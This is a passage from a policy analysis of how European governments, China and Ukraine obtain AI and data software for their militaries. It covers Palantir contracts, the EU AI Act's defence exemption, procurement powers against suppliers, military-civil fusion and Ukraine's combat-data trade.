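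Palantir was meanwhile leading a private review of how the ministry buys software. The review called for less paperwork and for expanding existing contracts without new competitions. Amin and Geoghegan (2026) report in *Revealed* that the ministry rejected only one of the review's 35 recommendations outright. Some of this advice resembles what AI firms told Bowne, and it may be sensible. But Palantir would benefit directly from fewer competitions, so the ministry should have asked someone else to lead the review.

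UK Parliament's *MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) summarises a committee report in which MPs call Britain's reliance on a few American providers a clear vulnerability. The committee was mainly concerned with civilian services such as health, but Palantir also handles military data. Britain has decided to invest £500 million in a domestic "sovereign AI" organisation, according to Digital Today.

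France is trying hardest to end its reliance on American suppliers. Its domestic intelligence agency is replacing Palantir with a French company, ChapsVision, and Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said the country "cannot accept new strategic dependencies in the digital sphere", as quoted in TRT World's *French spy agency ends Palantir contract in push for digital sovereignty*. The suspension of Anthropic's models added to French concern, according to Startmag. In January 2026 the French defence ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, France's leading developer of language models. It lets the armed forces use Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls. France is also building Arcadia, a military data platform with several suppliers.

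Germany has left Palantir off its shortlist for a similar platform. Thomas Daum, who heads the military's cyber defence, objected to giving a company's staff access to the national database, according to Euronews (2026). A person familiar with the shortlist told Reuters that the candidates can't match Palantir but should achieve about 80% of what is needed within a year. Whether that is enough depends on which functions are missing, since an army can manage without automatic briefing slides more easily than without software that locates enemy artillery.

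One possible supplier is Helsing, a German defence AI company that raised €600 million from investors in June 2025. In November 2026 it unveiled intelligence software called Clarity and said it could deliver an early version to the German brigade in Lithuania within months. The German government also scrutinises who owns its suppliers. It approved a contract with the drone maker Stark Defence only after assurances that Palantir's co-founder Peter Thiel, who held a stake in Stark, would have no control over its management or operations.

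| Buyer and supplier | Sum | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| NATO and Palantir | Not published | Bought in about six months |
| Britain and Palantir | £240 million | Three years, no competition |
| France and Mistral | Not published | Models run on infrastructure that France controls |
| France and Arcadia's suppliers | Not published | Some contracts due by the end of 2026; a version for use in the field by mid-2027 |
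| Germany and a supplier still to be chosen | Not published | Deployment planned from 2027, with German control of the data |

A European country that replaces an American supplier with a European one can still depend on a foreign company. *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival to Palantir's* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that French President Emmanuel Macron and German Chancellor Friedrich Merz agreed in July 2026 to develop a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defence, starting with Arcadia, a French platform. But *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports* (The Next Web) describes internal notes showing that German officials fear exchanging dependence on an American company for dependence on a French one. It also reports that Brussels has refused to fund Arcadia as a project of common interest.

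Waiting for a European product is also risky. *ReArm Europe* (2025), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, warns that most of the equipment in the EU's rearmament plan may arrive after 2030. The head of Dutch military intelligence has said that Russia could be ready to fight NATO before then. Clingendael therefore recommends using AI to improve the equipment that armies already have or will soon receive. A government that expects a war in three years has good reason to buy Maven now and replace it later, provided it keeps its data in a form that another system can read.

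The American firms in these cases have been eager to sell. Resistance has come from the US government or from European buyers worried about control. European governments and their suppliers have argued publicly about who holds the data and who can withdraw the product, but much less about what armies should be allowed to do with it.

### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

Article 2(3) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, exempts systems that are for sale or in use "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A company that sells software for screening job applicants in the EU will have to manage its risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, but the Act places none of these duties on a company that sells target-recognition software to an army.

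The EU AI Act's defence exemption depends on how people use a system. Constantin (2026) therefore overstates it in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, writing that the Act "excludes defence entirely". If Mistral sells one model to banks and to the army, the Act's rules for general-purpose models still apply to it. They require technical documentation and, for the most powerful models, an assessment of serious risks. If the police borrow an army's face-recognition system, their use of it also falls under the Act.

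The EU AI Act doesn't specify how accurate a military model must be, who has to approve a target, or whether an intelligence agency may use AI to profile residents in bulk. The laws of war, human rights law and national surveillance laws still apply, but lawmakers did not write most of them with language models in mind. A European company that wants to rule out such uses has to do so in its contract, as Anthropic did.

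### Could the American dispute happen in Europe?

Constantin argues that the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon could not unfold the same way in Europe. Because the AI Act exempts military systems, a European company that refused a military use could rely only on its contract. It would face no designation that it could challenge and have no regulator to turn to.

AI companies that work with the military rely on contract terms in both Europe and the United States. Anthropic did so, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk under procurement laws, not under a law on AI safety. European procurement laws grant similar powers. The EU's 2009 directive on defence procurement lets a buyer exclude a firm that is not reliable enough to rule out risks to national security, and lets it use secret evidence to decide. In Britain, the Procurement Act 2023 allows ministers to put a supplier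 on a debarment list on national security grounds. A company could challenge either decision in court.

Some governments have other ways to put pressure on a supplier. Großwald's *France's Updated LPM Is Law* (2026) describes a new French law that lets the government order strategic stocks and depart from procurement rules by decree during a "security alert". The law is better suited to artillery shells than to software, and it would probably be as hard to use against a company's usage policy as the American Defense Production Act.

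Suppose the French army asked Mistral to profile the owners of 200,000 phones in Marseille, and Mistral refused. The defence ministry could end the contract and try to bar Mistral from future ones as unreliable. Mistral could then sue, and a court would have to decide whether a supplier that openly enforces its terms is a security risk. That would closely resemble the American case. If OpenAI refused the same request from the Dutch army, the army could do little except buy from another company, because OpenAI is outside Dutch control.

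A dispute like the American one could therefore arise in Europe, but mainly in a country with its own advanced AI company. In most European countries, the government would more likely be the weaker side.

### China's military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining its civilian and military economies, so that the army can use technology from private firms and universities, and civilian industry can use the army's. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and in 2017 took charge of a new commission to oversee it. The state opens military tenders to private firms, funds joint laboratories and invests in companies whose products the army may want.

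The Chinese government can also compel companies to cooperate. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. An earlier law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian resources in an emergency. A company could not refuse such an order by citing its usage policy.

Much of China's system works through ordinary purchasing. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, examined more than 2,800 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. The winners included private firms and civilian universities as well as state-owned defence groups. Private firms have a commercial reason to bid, just as American ones do, so a contract is not evidence that anybody forced them.

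The best-documented military uses of Chinese commercial models involve DeepSeek. In 2025, Reuters found a dozen tenders from military bodies that mentioned its models. The state arms maker Norinco presented a military support vehicle that uses DeepSeek's technology to drive itself, and military hospitals have installed the company's models to help doctors plan treatment. These sources show that the army is interested in the models and has tried them, but tenders and exhibitions are much weaker evidence of what works in the field.

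They also reveal little about whether DeepSeek is willing to help the military, because an army engineer can download its open-weight models without asking. The licence for DeepSeek's early models banned military use, but the company switched to a standard open-source licence without that ban when it released R1 in January 2025. A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, but the US government has not published evidence that outsiders could check.

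A Chinese firm can probably decline military work quietly by not bidding, and it may have good reason to, since American sanctions can deprive it of foreign customers and advanced chips. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the civilian drone market, says it does not make products for military use, and in April 2022 it suspended business in both Russia and Ukraine. The Pentagon still lists it as a Chinese military company.

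Refusing the government in public would be far more dangerous for a Chinese AI company than for an American one. The Communist Party controls the courts, so a company that sued would have little hope of winning. No Chinese AI company is known to have fought its own military over contract terms as Anthropic did. A company that stays silent may be enthusiastic, afraid or refusing in private, and outsiders usually can't tell which. China is therefore good evidence that a state can obtain commercial AI for its military, but it tells us very little about whether companies would supply it if they were free to refuse.

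### What Ukraine trades with AI firms

Armies usually have too little data to train AI. Consumer companies collect billions of clicks from people who use their free services, but an army at peace has few recordings of real attacks. By contrast, a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected about two million hours of video from drone crews by the end of 2024.

A company can use such footage to teach a model what a tank looks like under a net, in snow or through a damaged camera. The footage quickly becomes outdated, because soldiers change their camouflage and tactics once they learn what the drones can see. A steady supply of new recordings is therefore more useful than one large archive. In January 2026, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the country would let allies train AI models on its combat data. Ukraine has a strong interest in making companies train their models on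 its servers, because a company that had its own copy of the recordings would have less reason to come back.

Ukraine also offers fast testing. Brave1, a government programme for defence technology, invites foreign companies to send their products, train Ukrainian crews online and receive reports from the front. A company can learn within weeks that jamming defeats its drone, and then fix the fault. Bowne's respondents had wanted this kind of contact with users, but few could get it from the Pentagon. However, a successful test against Russian jammers in one month does not show that a system is reliable in other conditions, and soldiers can be hurt or killed if an early version fails.

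In return, Ukraine gets technology that it might otherwise wait years for. Its forces widely use Palantir's Maven. Helsing has supplied attack drones and announced in 2025 that it would make 6,000 more of its HX-2 model for Ukraine. Some drones carry software that keeps them on course to a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. The American company Clearview AI offered its face-recognition service free in March 2022, and Ukraine used it to identify dead Russian soldiers, among other things.

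Companies have kept some limits even in this war. Helsing says that a person must make the critical decisions when its weapons are used to attack. Clearview's chief executive said that its service should not be the only means of identifying a person. SpaceX restricted the use of Starlink for controlling attack drones, and DJI stopped selling to both sides. Some of these limits were hard to enforce. Both armies kept flying DJI drones bought through intermediaries. Clearview could not observe whether soldiers at checkpoints made a second check.

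Russia's invasion made some firms more willing to help, since Clearview offered its service before it could have expected much payment. But Ukraine's terms were also attractive. Palantir gained experience there that it now uses to sell its software elsewhere, and it hopes to persuade Germany to buy it by arguing that it has worked in combat. This makes it hard to separate the firms' sympathy for Ukraine from their commercial interest.

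Like Ukraine, Russia has a war, combat data and an army that needs better software, yet Western technology companies left the country or cut back their business there, partly because sanctions made many sales illegal. Still, this suggests that data and fast testing attract a firm only if it can accept the customer. The terms also matter a great deal once a firm accepts a customer, and Ukraine's may become less attractive after the war, when it will have no new combat data to offer.
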